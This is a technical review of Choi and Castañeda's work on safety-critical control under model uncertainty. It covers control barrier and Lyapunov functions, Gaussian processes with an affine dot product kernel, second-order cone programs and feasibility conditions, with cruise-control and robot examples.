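# Jason J. Choi and Fernando Castañeda on safety-critical control with Gaussian processes under model uncertainty

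## Before 2020: safety constraints that depend on a model

Safety-critical control is the branch of control theory for machines that must stay out of certain states. A car must not run into the one ahead of it, and a robot crossing a stream on stepping stones must not miss the next stone. The best-developed methods start from a mathematical model of how the machine moves and derive commands that provably keep it safe. But the proof applies only to the model, and if the real car is much heavier than the modeled one, the same commands may not keep it safe.

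Jason J. Choi, who now directs the SCI Autonomy Lab at UCLA, and Fernando Castañeda began working on this problem at the University of California, Berkeley, with Bike Zhang, Claire Tomlin and Koushil Sreenath. They aimed to design controllers that keep a machine stable and safe even when its equations of motion are partly wrong, including the terms that describe how it responds to commands.

### Stability and safety as constraints on the command

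The state x of a machine is the smallest set of variables that fixes its present condition, typically positions and velocities. The command u is whatever the controller can set, such as motor torques. In most robots the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as Castaneda Garcia-Rozas (2023) (Castañeda's full surname) explains in the doctoral thesis *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty*:

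dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Control theorists call such a system control-affine. f(x) is the motion without any command, and g(x) describes how a command changes that motion. Both can be any nonlinear functions of x that are locally Lipschitz (they never change infinitely fast), which ensures that the equation has a unique solution for at least some time.

A controller that stabilizes the system brings it to a target state, by convention x = 0. The standard tool is a control Lyapunov function (CLF), V. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and unboundedly large far away, and at every state other than the target some command makes it decrease. By the chain rule,

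dV/dt = LfV(x) + LgV(x)u, with LfV = ∇V·f and LgV = ∇V·g.

LfV is the part of V's rate of change that occurs without a command, and LgV is the factor that multiplies the command. Choi and Castañeda require dV/dt + λV ≤ 0 for some positive λ, which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt).

Safety has a parallel tool, the control barrier function (CBF), B, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. At every state, some command must satisfy

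LfB(x) + LgB(x)u + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where γ is a strictly increasing, unbounded function with γ(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set B is large, so the inequality allows it to fall quickly. Near the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and on the boundary itself B may not fall at all. If the gradient of B is nowhere zero on the boundary, any Lipschitz controller that obeys the inequality keeps the state in the safe set once it has started there. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, name the main attraction of this: staying safe forever is a question about the distant future, and a CBF turns it into a condition on the present command.

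In 2014 the control theorists Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada put the two conditions into a single optimization problem. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, write it as follows:

minimize ‖u‖² + p d² over u and d, subject to

LfV(x) + LgV(x)u + λV(x) ≤ d (the CLF constraint)

LfB(x) + LgB(x)u + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0 (the CBF constraint)

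This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and a computer can solve it at every control step. The slack variable d relaxes the CLF constraint, with a penalty weighted by p. The CBF constraint has no slack, so when the two conflict, the controller gives up stability rather than safety. A common variant drops the CLF constraint and minimizes ‖u − u_ref‖², where u_ref is the command from another controller designed without regard to safety. This variant is a safety filter. It leaves u_ref unchanged when u_ref satisfies the CBF constraint and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

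Both constraints contain f and g, and here the trouble starts. The designer does not have the true plant (f, g), only a nominal model (f̃, g̃). Write L̃fB and L̃gB for the two parts of B's rate of change as computed from the nominal model. The mismatch term is the true rate minus the predicted one:

Δ(x,u) = [LfB(x) − L̃fB(x)] + [LgB(x) − L̃gB(x)]u

The true CBF constraint is then L̃fB + L̃gB u + Δ(x,u) + γ(B) ≥ 0, where only Δ is unknown. Δ is a single number for each state and command, no matter how many state variables the machine has, and it contains all of the model error that matters for that constraint. It is also affine in u, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends only on the state and a part that multiplies the command. V has a mismatch term of the same form.

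This reduction assumes that V and B, which the authors design on the nominal model, are also a valid CLF and CBF for the true plant. The authors point out that this holds for an important class, the feedback linearizable systems (those in which a suitable command can cancel the nonlinearities), if model and plant have the same degree of actuation. For other systems, finding a valid CBF under uncertainty is a separate research problem that learning Δ does not solve.

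### One instant of cruise control

The authors' recurring example is a car that tries to reach 24 m/s behind another car driving at a constant 14 m/s. The state consists of the speed v and the gap z, and the command u is the force at the wheels:

dv/dt = (u − F(v))/m, dz/dt = 14 − v

Here m is the mass and F(v) = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v² is the rolling resistance. (The papers print the 1/m that multiplies u in the gap row, but it belongs in the speed row.) The CLF is V = (v − 24)². The CBF is B = z − 1.8v, which is non-negative when the gap is at least the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. In the nominal model, m = 1650 kg and the resistance coefficients are 0.1, 5 and 0.25. All four values are twice as large in the true plant.

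When v = 20 m/s and z = 40 m, B = 4, so the car is still inside the safe set. If we choose γ(B) = B for illustration, B may fall at a rate of at most 4 per second. The constraint works out as follows.

| | Nominal model | True plant |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1650 kg | 3300 kg |
| Rolling resistance at 20 m/s | 200.1 N | 400.2 N |
| LfB | −5.782 | −5.782 |
| LgB, per newton | −0.001091 | −0.000545 |
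| Least braking force that satisfies the constraint | 1633 N | 3267 N |

The CLF constraint conflicts with the safety constraint because the car is below its desired speed. With d = 0, only a forward force could satisfy the CLF constraint, so the program would have no solution without the slack variable. With the slack variable, the program built on the nominal model returns the least braking that is safe under that model, 1633 N. In the model, this slows the car by 1.11 m/s² and B falls at exactly the permitted rate. The true car slows by only 0.62 m/s², so its B falls at about 4.89 per second, which violates the safety constraint by 0.89.

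If the constraint is violated at one instant, the proof no longer applies, although B is still positive and there has been no collision. A controller that keeps underbraking can lose the whole margin.

Rolling resistance doubles along with mass, so F/m and LfB are the same in both columns of the table. The error therefore comes entirely from the input's effect, Δ(x,u) = 0.000545u. This is zero when the car coasts and −0.89 at 1633 N of braking, so observing only a coasting car would never reveal that the model is wrong.

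### Gaussian process regression

Δ can be learned from recorded motion. Over a short sampling interval, the controller compares the observed average rate of change of B with the rate that the nominal model predicts. The difference is one noisy measurement of Δ at that state and command. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020) stress in *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems* that only the sum of the state-dependent and command-dependent parts can be measured, so neither part can be fitted on its own data.

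A Gaussian process (GP) is a way of fitting a function to such measurements that also yields an error bar at every point. It treats the unknown function's values at any finite set of points as jointly Gaussian random variables. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the values at x and x′. With a typical kernel the covariance is high for neighbouring points and fades with distance, so a measurement is informative about its surroundings and nearly useless far away. Suppose the measurements, collected in a vector y, have noise variance σₙ². Let K be the matrix of covariances between all pairs of measured points and c(x) the column of covariances between a new point x and each measured point. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at x has mean and variance

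μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(x,x), and the data can only lower it. With one measurement, k(x,x) = 1 and σₙ² = 0.01, the prediction at the measured point is 0.99 times the measured value, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Far from that point, the prediction is zero with a standard deviation of 1. The measured values y do not appear in the variance formula, so for a given kernel the measurement locations determine the uncertainty.

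### Learning the error, with and without the command

Older methods handled model error without learning a function. Robust controllers are designed for the worst case within an assumed error bound, so they are unsafe if the bound is too small and overly conservative if it is too large. Adaptive controllers adjust during operation but usually require the error to have a special structure that is hard to verify in advance. GPs offered a way to derive an error bound from data.

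Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) gave an early example in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*. They fix a controller and a Lyapunov function V and ask from which states the real system will settle at its target. They use a GP to learn the error in the dynamics model. Because dV/dt is linear in that error, its prediction is also Gaussian. The algorithm checks dV/dt on a grid and finds the largest level set of V on which its upper confidence limit is negative, with a small margin to cover the gaps between grid points. It then measures the system at the most uncertain state inside this certified region, updates the GP and repeats. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region it certifies lies within the true region of attraction. The guarantee requires a bound on how irregular the unknown error can be, and they tested the method only in simulation.

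The controller in that scheme never changes, so u is a function of x and the learned error depends on the state alone. This is enough to certify an existing controller, but not to choose u with a program that uses the learned constraint, because the data cover one command per state and the program may pick another. *An Uncertainty-Based Control Lyapunov Approach for Control-Affine Systems Modeled by Gaussian Process* (Umlauft, Pöhler and Hirche, 2018) brought GPs to the design of CLFs, and others used them in programs that select the command. These methods still assumed that the command does not affect the error. This assumption remained common in 2020. For example, *Learning-Based Safety-Stability-Driven Control for Safety-Critical Systems under Model Uncertainties* (2020) models the plant as f(x) + g(x)u + d(x), with f and g known and a GP for d(x).

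Because d(x) depends only on the state, it cannot represent the cruise-control error above, where the mismatch at a single state is 0, −0.89 or −1.78 for braking forces of 0, 1633 or 3267 N. If the training data came from gentle driving, d(x) would be close to zero with a narrow error bar, and the filter would brake too little. Errors like this occur in real mechanical systems. The inertia matrix determines how strongly a force accelerates each part, so any uncertainty about masses or inertias is also uncertainty about g, as Castañeda and colleagues observed in 2020. They knew of one GP method that handled uncertain input effects in CBF constraints, but it lacked an analysis of the prediction's confidence, and its optimization problem was not always convex.

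Other researchers had already used supervised learning to model the errors in CLF and CBF constraints. Choi and Castañeda first worked on the problem with Tomlin and Sreenath in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2020), using a neural network rather than a GP. They trained one network to output the mismatch in all the constraints together, including how it depends on the command u. For each constraint, the network returns a state-dependent number and a vector that multiplies u. They tested it on a simulation of RABBIT, a planar five-link walking robot with 14 state variables and four motors. For this robot, f and g have 70 entries in total, while the mismatch in each constraint has five. With one CLF, two CBFs and two contact-force constraints, the network has 25 outputs.

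The network is trained by trial and error as the simulated robot walks under the quadratic program, with the network's current corrections and random noise for exploration added. The reward is higher when the estimated rates of change are closer to the measured ones, and a penalty applies when the robot fails. The true plant had twice the mass and inertia of the nominal model. Training the full controller took 133 episodes of ten steps each, about an hour and a quarter on an ordinary desktop processor.

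On flat ground, the trained controller walked stably, while both the uncorrected program and an adaptive controller failed. It also stayed upright with torso loads of up to 72 kg, 225% of the robot's weight, although its training had not included that kind of error. An alternative that corrected the robot's dynamics but not the CLF constraint stayed upright with up to 53 kg, which is some evidence for directly learning how the mismatch affects the constraint.

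The safety test was a row of randomly spaced stepping stones, with a 5 cm window for each step length. The trained controller hit all 20 stones and respected the friction limit throughout. The uncorrected program missed its window after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs. When the original, lighter robot carried the extra weight instead, the controller met its constraints for loads between 43 and 72 kg. One would expect a lower limit, because the correction was learned for a robot twice as heavy as its model.

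Choi and colleagues acknowledged several limitations. The nominal controller has to work on the real machine long enough for learning to begin. Training succeeded with a plant at 0.7 times the modelled mass and inertia, where the controller lasted one step, but failed at 0.5 times, where it lasted 0.06 seconds. Measuring rates of change by numerical differentiation may be noisy on hardware. Once friction limits are added to the other constraints, the program is not guaranteed to have a solution, though in practice it had one far more often after training.

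Another limitation, more serious for safety, is that the program treats the network's output as the true mismatch. If the estimate is off by 0.89 at some state, nothing in the program accounts for the error, so the CBF constraint can hold in the program while the real system violates it. Along with its estimate, a GP provides σ, a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. In the spring of 2020, Choi and Castañeda still objected that GPs can scale poorly with the number of state variables, though this matters much less when the GP has to learn only the scalar Δ. By November they had switched to GPs, which required a new kernel, affine in the command, and a different kind of optimization program.

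## 2020 to 2021: a stabilizing controller that learns input effects

Castañeda and Choi posted their first GP controller in November 2020 and presented it at the 2021 American Control Conference. It handles only stability, so its program has a CLF constraint but no CBF constraint. The controller chooses u by optimization, so the GP's mean and standard deviation must depend on u in a simple way. Otherwise a computer could not reliably solve the program within one control step, which lasts a few hundredths of a second.

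### Putting the affine structure into the kernel

With a single command u, the mismatch is Δ(x,u) = Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x)u, and measurements give only the sum. Subtracting two measurements would isolate Δ₂ only if the machine received different commands in exactly the same state, which rarely happens. Castañeda and colleagues therefore fit one GP to the sum and build its affine dependence on u into the kernel.

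Suppose that Δ₁ and Δ₂ are independent GPs with mean zero and kernels k₁ and k₂. The cross terms vanish, and the covariance between the mismatch at (x,u) and at (x′,u′) is

k((x,u), (x′,u′)) = k₁(x,x′) + u·u′·k₂(x,x′).

For m commands, write ū for the column vector (1, u₁, …, uₘ). The general form is

k((x,u), (x′,u′)) = ūᵀ diag(k₁(x,x′), …, kₘ₊₁(x,x′)) ū′,

which the authors call the affine dot product (ADP) kernel. It is positive definite whenever its component kernels are, so the usual GP formulas apply. Let w = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y, a vector of weights that depends only on the data. For one command, the mean becomes

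μ(x,u) = Σⱼ wⱼ[k₁(x,xⱼ) + u·uⱼ·k₂(x,xⱼ)] = b₁(x) + b₂(x)u,

with b₁ = Σⱼ wⱼk₁(x,xⱼ) and b₂ = Σⱼ wⱼuⱼk₂(x,xⱼ). The mean is affine in u, as Δ itself is. The variance starts at k₁(x,x) + u²k₂(x,x), and the data subtract a quadratic form in covariances that are themselves affine in u. The result is quadratic:

σ²(x,u) = ūᵀ C(x) ū,

where C(x) is a positive semidefinite matrix that depends on the state and the data but not on the command.

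A similar kernel already existed for estimating the two vector fields separately in systems with one command. Castañeda and colleagues extended it to any number of commands and derived the mean and variance of the sum, which the controller needs.

The structure also helps prediction. Kazemian, Sattar and Dean (2024), in *Random Features Approximation for Control-Affine Systems*, trained several models on 8,859 measurements from a simulated double pendulum with a motor at each joint. A standard kernel that treats state and command as one combined input predicted less accurately than the ADP kernel. In their control test, the nominal controller failed to balance the pendulum, while controllers with learned affine models succeeded. Those controllers used only the mean prediction, so the test supports the kernel but is not evidence for the uncertainty margin.

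### Why one repeated command is not enough

If every measurement uses the same command, infinitely many pairs (Δ₁, Δ₂) fit the data equally well. The GP does not hide this, because the variance stays large for other commands. Take a single state with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01:

| Data at this state | σ at u = 1 | σ at u = 0 | σ at u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
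| 100 measurements at u = 1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| One at u = 1, one at u = −1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Repeating a measurement a hundred times at u = 1 does not reduce the uncertainty at u = −1, because the kernel's covariance between the two is 1 + (1)(−1) = 0. Two measurements with different commands are far more informative. In system identification, this need for varied commands is called persistency of excitation. Ordinary operating data have little of this variation, because a fixed feedback controller gives only one command per state.

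### A convex program

Suppose for now that the true mismatch lies within β standard deviations of the mean. The largest possible rate of change of V is then the nominal rate plus μ + βσ, and the controller solves:

minimize ‖u‖² + p d² over u and d, subject to

L̃fV(x) + L̃gV(x)u + μ(x,u) + βσ(x,u) + λV(x) ≤ d

Factor C(x) as LᵀL, so that σ is the length of the vector Lū. Moving the other terms to the right gives

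β‖L(x)ū‖ ≤ d − λV(x) − [L̃fV(x) + b₁(x)] − [L̃gV(x) + b₂(x)]u.

The left side is the length of a vector that is affine in u, and the right side is an affine expression in u and d. This is a second-order cone constraint, and the commands that satisfy it form a convex set. The objective can be put in the same form, since minimizing ‖u‖² + p d² amounts to minimizing a number t subject to ‖(u, √p·d)‖ ≤ t. The whole problem is therefore a second-order cone program (SOCP), which the authors call the GP-CLF-SOCP. A solver can reliably find its global minimum. With an arbitrary kernel, σ could rise and fall several times as u varies, and finding the global minimum would not be assured.

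The slack variable d ensures that the program always has a solution, but it weakens the guarantee to dV/dt ≤ −λV + d, so V can shrink more slowly than intended or even grow. The program can use slack even when some command satisfies the constraint without it. The penalty p d² has zero slope at d = 0, so a small violation adds very little to the penalty and reduces control effort. If the constraint were simply 1 + u ≤ d, the optimum would be d = 1/(1 + p), about 0.01 for p = 100, although u = −1 satisfies the constraint with no slack. A large p makes this effect negligible, but it cannot eliminate the slack where the uncertainty is so great that no command satisfies the constraint with d = 0.

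### The confidence multiplier

The argument now depends on β, which Castañeda and colleagues take from a theorem in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). In that paper, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues studied how to find the maximum of an unknown function through noisy trials.

The theorem requires Δ to belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and to have a norm of at most B there. This space contains the functions that one can build as weighted sums of the kernel centred at various points, together with their limits. The norm measures how strongly a function varies by the kernel's standard: its values at two points can differ by at most the norm times a distance that the kernel defines. A gentle function has a small norm and a jagged one a large norm. For the ADP kernel, the squared norm of Δ is the sum of the squared norms of its parts. The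 measurement noise must have mean zero and never exceed σₙ in size. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ(x,u) − Δ(x,u)| ≤ βσ(x,u), with β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³((N+1)/δ),

for all states and admissible commands at once and for every number of measurements N. The information gain γ is the most that N + 1 measurements, taken at the best possible points, could reduce the uncertainty about the function. For a GP it equals the largest attainable value of ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²).

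The pendulum simulation uses N = 425 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then ln(8520) ≈ 9.05 and its cube is about 741, so even with B = 0 the formula gives β ≈ 470√γ. In the table's example, a single measurement at u = 1 provides ½ ln(201) ≈ 2.65 units of information, so β exceeds 760. Where σ is 0.07, the margin βσ would exceed 50, although σ was at most 1.41 before any data.

Castañeda and colleagues report a confidence level of 95% for this simulation but not the β they used. Their controller behaved almost like one that knows the true plant, which is hard to reconcile with a margin of that size, so the actual β was probably far smaller. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, observe that control engineers commonly make this kind of substitution, replacing the theoretical multiplier with a constant of their own choosing.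 Such controllers may work well, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to them.

Much of the excess was avoidable even in 2020. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, had proved a bound with

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the size of the noise. For B = R = 1, γ = 10 and the same N and δ, the older formula gives about 1,490 and this one 6.3. Fiedler and colleagues then removed the need to estimate γ, which can be hard to compute, by using the actual data:

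β = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ).

Here λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance assumed in the GP. In tests with 50 noisy measurements, β was between 4.2 and 5.0 for δ from 0.1 to 0.0001. They drew 10,000 data sets for each of 50 functions, and the error band contained the true function every time. Since the ADP kernel is an ordinary kernel, this β could be used directly in the SOCP.

The norm bound B is harder to repair. Castañeda and colleagues write that B is usually unknown but that trial and error suffices in practice. Trial and error can show that a value is too small, when the system leaves its error band, but it cannot prove that a value is large enough. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive B from what they typically know about a machine. In their experiments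 on tuning under safety constraints, too small a B led to significant safety violations. They propose using a known limit on how fast the function can change instead. Engineers can often justify such a limit from physics, but the resulting error band lacks the form μ ± βσ and would not fit the cone program as it stands.

Others try to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that deliberately overestimates it, with statistical guarantees that assume the unknown function is random. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, object that a plant is usually fixed, though unknown. They sample the function on finer and finer grids, track how the norm of the interpolating function grows, and extrapolate to its limit. In 15 of 16 test cases with a known finite norm,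 their estimated upper bound was at least the true value, and in the other it fell short by 0.00007. But the method needs noise-free samples on a dense grid in few dimensions, and its theory does not cover the popular Gaussian kernel. Measurements of Δ from a moving robot are noisy and scattered, so B remains an assumption for this controller.

The theorem also assumes that the kernel is given, whereas Castañeda and colleagues fit its parameters to the data. In the 2021 tests by Fiedler and colleagues, the guarantee held when the GP's length scale was shorter than that of the true function's kernel. When it was longer (0.5 instead of 0.2), 13 of 50 functions left the error band more often than δ = 0.0001 allows. A modified bound restored coverage, but its bands were about 95 units wide on average, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

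The noise assumption also has a smaller flaw. The authors obtain dV/dt from the difference between successive values of V, which adds a systematic error that is proportional to the square of the sampling interval and need not average to zero. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that holds with certainty for any noise of limited size, including biased and correlated noise. It keeps the form μ ± βσ and still requires a valid B. If each noise value is at most Γ in size and the user sets the GP's noise variance to NΓ², β is at most √(B² + 1), though this setting also makes σ larger.

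### Collecting data outward from the target

The training data must include varied commands in the region where the controller will operate. Castañeda and colleagues collect this data in episodes, using level sets of V as a guide. Let Ω_c be the set of states where V is at most c. They begin with c small enough that the nominal controller still stabilizes the true plant, run that controller from random states in Ω_c, and train a first GP.

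Each episode then expands the region:

1. In a ring just outside the current level set, the algorithm finds the combinations of state and command where σ is largest.
2. It starts short runs from those states with those commands. At every step it checks whether some admissible command would make the upper limit on dV/dt negative, which is itself a small SOCP. It raises c until this check fails.
3. It adds the data from inside the new level set and retrains the GP.

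If the check succeeds at every state of Ω_c other than the target, the whole set lies in the target's region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. But the algorithm checks only the states that its runs visit. The authors acknowledge that this does not meet the theorem's condition and that an exhaustive check would scale poorly with the number of state variables. They add, correctly, that an error in the estimated region does not affect the controller's bound on dV/dt. However, a user who trusts the estimated region could still start the machine at a state from which it cannot recover.

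The scheme borrows from the active learning method that Berkenkamp and colleagues developed to stay safe while learning, but Castañeda's group wanted to collect data efficiently offline. Starting a run at any chosen state with any chosen command is easy in a simulator but often impossible on hardware.

### Two simulated machines

The first test was an inverted pendulum with a true mass of 2 kg and a modelled mass of 1 kg. As in the cruise-control example, the mass error makes the modelled effect of the input wrong. Seven episodes yielded 425 data points. The nominal controller still brought the pendulum upright, but more slowly than intended. The GP-CLF-SOCP closely followed the controller based on the true plant. Another comparison controller learned only Δ₁, as earlier GP methods did. On a laptop, one control step, including the GP prediction, took 9.1 ms on average and 25.7 ms at most.

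The other test used a kinematic bicycle, a simple vehicle model with five state variables and two commands, for acceleration and steering rate. The nominal model had no friction. In the true plant, friction slowed the vehicle, acceleration commands had 1.5 times their modelled effect, and steering commands had 0.75 times. The vehicle started slightly off course at a speed of 2 and had to settle into travel along a straight line at a speed of 5. The nominal controller oscillated around the line, while the GP-CLF-SOCP converged to it.

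| | Pendulum | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| State variables / commands | 2 / 1 | 5 / 2 |
| Training points | 425 | 961 |
| Mean time per step | 9.1 ms | 10.3 ms |
| Longest step | 25.7 ms | 20.4 ms |

The bicycle's sampling time was 20 ms, so the slowest step overran it by 0.4 ms. Training time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the time to compute σ grows with the square, so a robot that needs many more data points would exceed its time limit.

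These runs show that the learned constraint can be accurate enough to restore most of the lost performance. They do not test the 95% figure, which would require repeating the learning on many data sets and counting the failures, as Fiedler and colleagues did for their bound. The model errors were also mild, because fixed factors on the commands and simple friction are much easier to learn than, say, a slipping foot.

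### Learning the whole dynamics instead

Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues were also working on uncertain input effects at the time. In *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* (2019), they learn f and g directly. For the bicycle, these have 15 entries, whereas Δ has three parts. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) is the extended version.

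They treat the n × (m+1) matrix [f(x) g(x)] as a matrix-variate GP. Its covariance is the Kronecker product of a matrix function S(x,x′), which describes correlations between columns, and a constant matrix A, which describes correlations between rows. New data change S but preserve this product structure. Training on N measurements therefore requires inverting an N × N matrix, instead of the Nn × Nn matrix needed when correlations are unrestricted. This structure requires all columns to share the same pattern of correlation between rows, and the noise covariance to be proportional to A.

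The predicted dV/dt is again Gaussian, with a mean affine in u and variance (ūᵀSū)(∇VᵀA∇V), where S is the updated function at the current state. The variance is quadratic in u, so the 2020 version also leads to an SOCP, which is convex, unlike the problem in the 2019 version. The objection by Castañeda and colleagues that learning the full dynamics scales poorly is also somewhat weaker, since the computation needed for training grows with the cube of N in both methods.

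The two approaches differ mainly in what their probabilities mean. Dhiman and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are a random draw from the GP prior, so for a probability of 95% at the current state, the multiplier is the normal quantile, 1.645. Castañeda and colleagues assume a fixed plant and want a bound that holds at all states at once, so they need B and a larger β. Dhiman and colleagues leave such a guarantee to future work.

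A model of f and g works for any V or B, whereas a GP for Δ is specific to one of them and must be refitted when the designer changes it. Dhiman and colleagues also handle constraints that the command affects only through higher derivatives, and they calculate how long a command stays safe before the controller must compute a new one. However, learning Δ requires less of the data, since the GP does not have to represent errors that have no effect on V.

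Dhiman and colleagues include a safety constraint without slack, so their program can have no solution. They suggest using this as a signal to hand control to a person or gather more data.

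## 2021: when the safety constraint has a solution

The 2020 program always had a solution because its only constraint contained a slack variable. A safety constraint cannot have a slack variable, since the program could then violate the constraint whenever the penalty was small enough. In June 2021 Castañeda and colleagues added a CBF constraint without slack and worked out exactly when the new program has a solution.

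The controller uses two GPs with ADP kernels, one for the mismatch in V and one for the mismatch in B. At every control step it solves:

minimize ‖u‖² + p d² over u and d, subject to

L̃fV(x) + L̃gV(x)u + μ_V(x,u) + βσ_V(x,u) + λV(x) ≤ d

L̃fB(x) + L̃gB(x)u + μ_B(x,u) − βσ_B(x,u) + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0

This program is the GP-CBF-CLF-SOCP. Its second constraint subtracts βσ_B to guard against B falling faster than predicted. If the true mismatch lies within β standard deviations of the mean, every command that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the true CBF constraint. A slack variable relaxes the first constraint, so only the second can leave the program without a solution.

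### Why a safe command can disappear

When the model is known, the CBF constraint is linear in u. If LgB is not zero, a large enough command in the right direction satisfies it, however fast B would fall without a command. If LgB is zero, the definition of a CBF ensures that LfB + γ(B) is at least zero, so every command satisfies the constraint.

With a learned model, a larger command raises the predicted rate of change of B, but it also raises the uncertainty term βσ_B, which the program subtracts. If βσ_B grows faster, a larger command makes the safety constraint harder to satisfy.

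To compare the two, let v be the predicted LfB plus γ(B), and w the predicted LgB. Both predictions combine the nominal model with the GP's mean. Let G be the square root of the GP's variance matrix C. The constraint becomes

β‖G[1; u]‖ ≤ wu + v.

The right side is the predicted value of the CBF constraint, and the left side is the margin for uncertainty. The left side equals ‖Qu + r‖, where r is β times the first column of G and Q is β times the other columns.

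### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Let ψ = [v w]. The right side equals (ψG⁻¹)(G[1; u]), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖ψG⁻¹‖ · ‖G[1; u]‖. The constraint can therefore hold only if ‖ψG⁻¹‖ ≥ β, or equivalently

ψC⁻¹ψᵀ ≥ β².

Castañeda and colleagues derive this necessary condition in more steps, using the matrix H = β²C − ψᵀψ. Squaring both sides of the constraint gives [1 uᵀ]H[1; u] ≤ 0, which no command u can satisfy if H is positive definite (meaning zᵀHz is positive for every nonzero z).

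Because ψC⁻¹ψᵀ is quadratic in ψ, it loses the sign of ψ. It is large whether the GP predicts with high confidence that some command is safe or that some command is unsafe. The condition is therefore necessary for a solution to exist, but not sufficient.

For a sufficient condition, consider a command αe, where e is a direction of unit length and α is large. The predicted benefit grows like α|we|, if the sign of e is chosen well, and the margin grows like α‖Qe‖. If |we| exceeds ‖Qe‖, the benefit eventually wins, whatever v and r are. Such a direction exists exactly when the matrix

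F = QᵀQ − wᵀw

has a negative eigenvalue. The authors write λ† for its smallest eigenvalue and e† for the corresponding unit eigenvector. If λ† < 0, the program has a solution, and one safe command is

u = α · sgn(we†) · e†, for any sufficiently large α.

In the later paper on online learning, Castañeda and colleagues call F the feasibility tradeoff matrix. They point out that F has at most one negative eigenvalue, because wᵀw has rank one and QᵀQ is positive definite.

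With a single command, λ† = β²s − w², where s is the variance of the predicted LgB. This is negative when |w| > β√s, which means the predicted effect of the command is more than β standard deviations from zero, so its sign is known with the required confidence. In the cruise-control example, the model must predict with that confidence that braking helps, but its estimate of how much does not have to be precise.

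When there are several commands, e† favours those whose effects are well known. Suppose β = 2 and two commands have the same predicted effect, w = [0.5 0.5], but the standard deviations of their effects are 0.1 and 0.5, without correlation. Then λ† = −0.27 and e† is about (0.97, 0.24), so the safe direction uses about four times as much of the first command as of the second.

This condition needs only one well-understood direction, so it demands much less of the data than persistency of excitation, which requires varied commands in every direction. A controller can also compute λ† before it tries to solve the program, and the authors proposed using λ† to decide which data to keep.

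### The exact condition and its geometry

Squaring the constraint gives an equivalent form, provided that wu + v ≥ 0 is also required. Castañeda and colleagues use this form to show that the constraint has a solution if and only if ψC⁻¹ψᵀ ≥ β² and one of three cases holds.

| Case | Additional requirement | Commands that satisfy the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| λ† < 0 | None | An unbounded region with a hyperbolic edge |
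| λ† > 0 | wu₁ + v ≥ 0, where u₁ = −F⁻¹(Qᵀr − wᵀv) | A bounded, elliptical region |
| λ† = 0 | wu₀ + v > 0, where u₀ = −(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀr | An unbounded region with a parabolic edge |

The cases are easiest to picture with two commands. Plotted above the plane of possible commands, the margin t = ‖Qu + r‖ forms a bowl, one sheet of a hyperboloid, whose sides approach a cone. Its lowest point is at u₀, the command with the least uncertain effect. The prediction t = wu + v is a tilted plane, and a command satisfies the constraint if the plane is at or above the bowl there.

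If λ† is negative, the plane is steeper than the cone in some direction, so it eventually rises above the bowl. A smaller v lowers the plane, but this only moves the crossing farther out.

If λ† is positive, the cone is steeper than the plane in every direction. The plane can then cut off only a bounded piece of the bowl, and if the plane is too low, it misses the bowl. It may instead cut the bowl's mirror image below t = 0, where the squared inequality holds but the prediction is negative. The theorem therefore also has a condition on the prediction's sign at u₁, the command that minimizes the squared expression.

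If λ† is zero, the plane runs parallel to the cone in one direction. It then meets the bowl only if it lies above the cone, and the requirement at u₀ tests whether it does.

### A one-command example

For example, if β = 2, w = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25 + su², the constraint is √(1 + 4su²) ≤ 0.5u + v, and λ† = 4s − 0.25.

| | s | v | λ† | Commands that satisfy the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.04 | −1 | −0.09 | 11.1 and above |
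| (b) | 0.09 | −1 | 0.11 | None |
| (c) | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.11 | −0.79 to 14.4 |
| (d) | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 to 7.96 |

In (a), the right side is non-negative only for u ≥ 2. Squaring then gives 0.09u² − u ≥ 0, so u must be at least 11.1.

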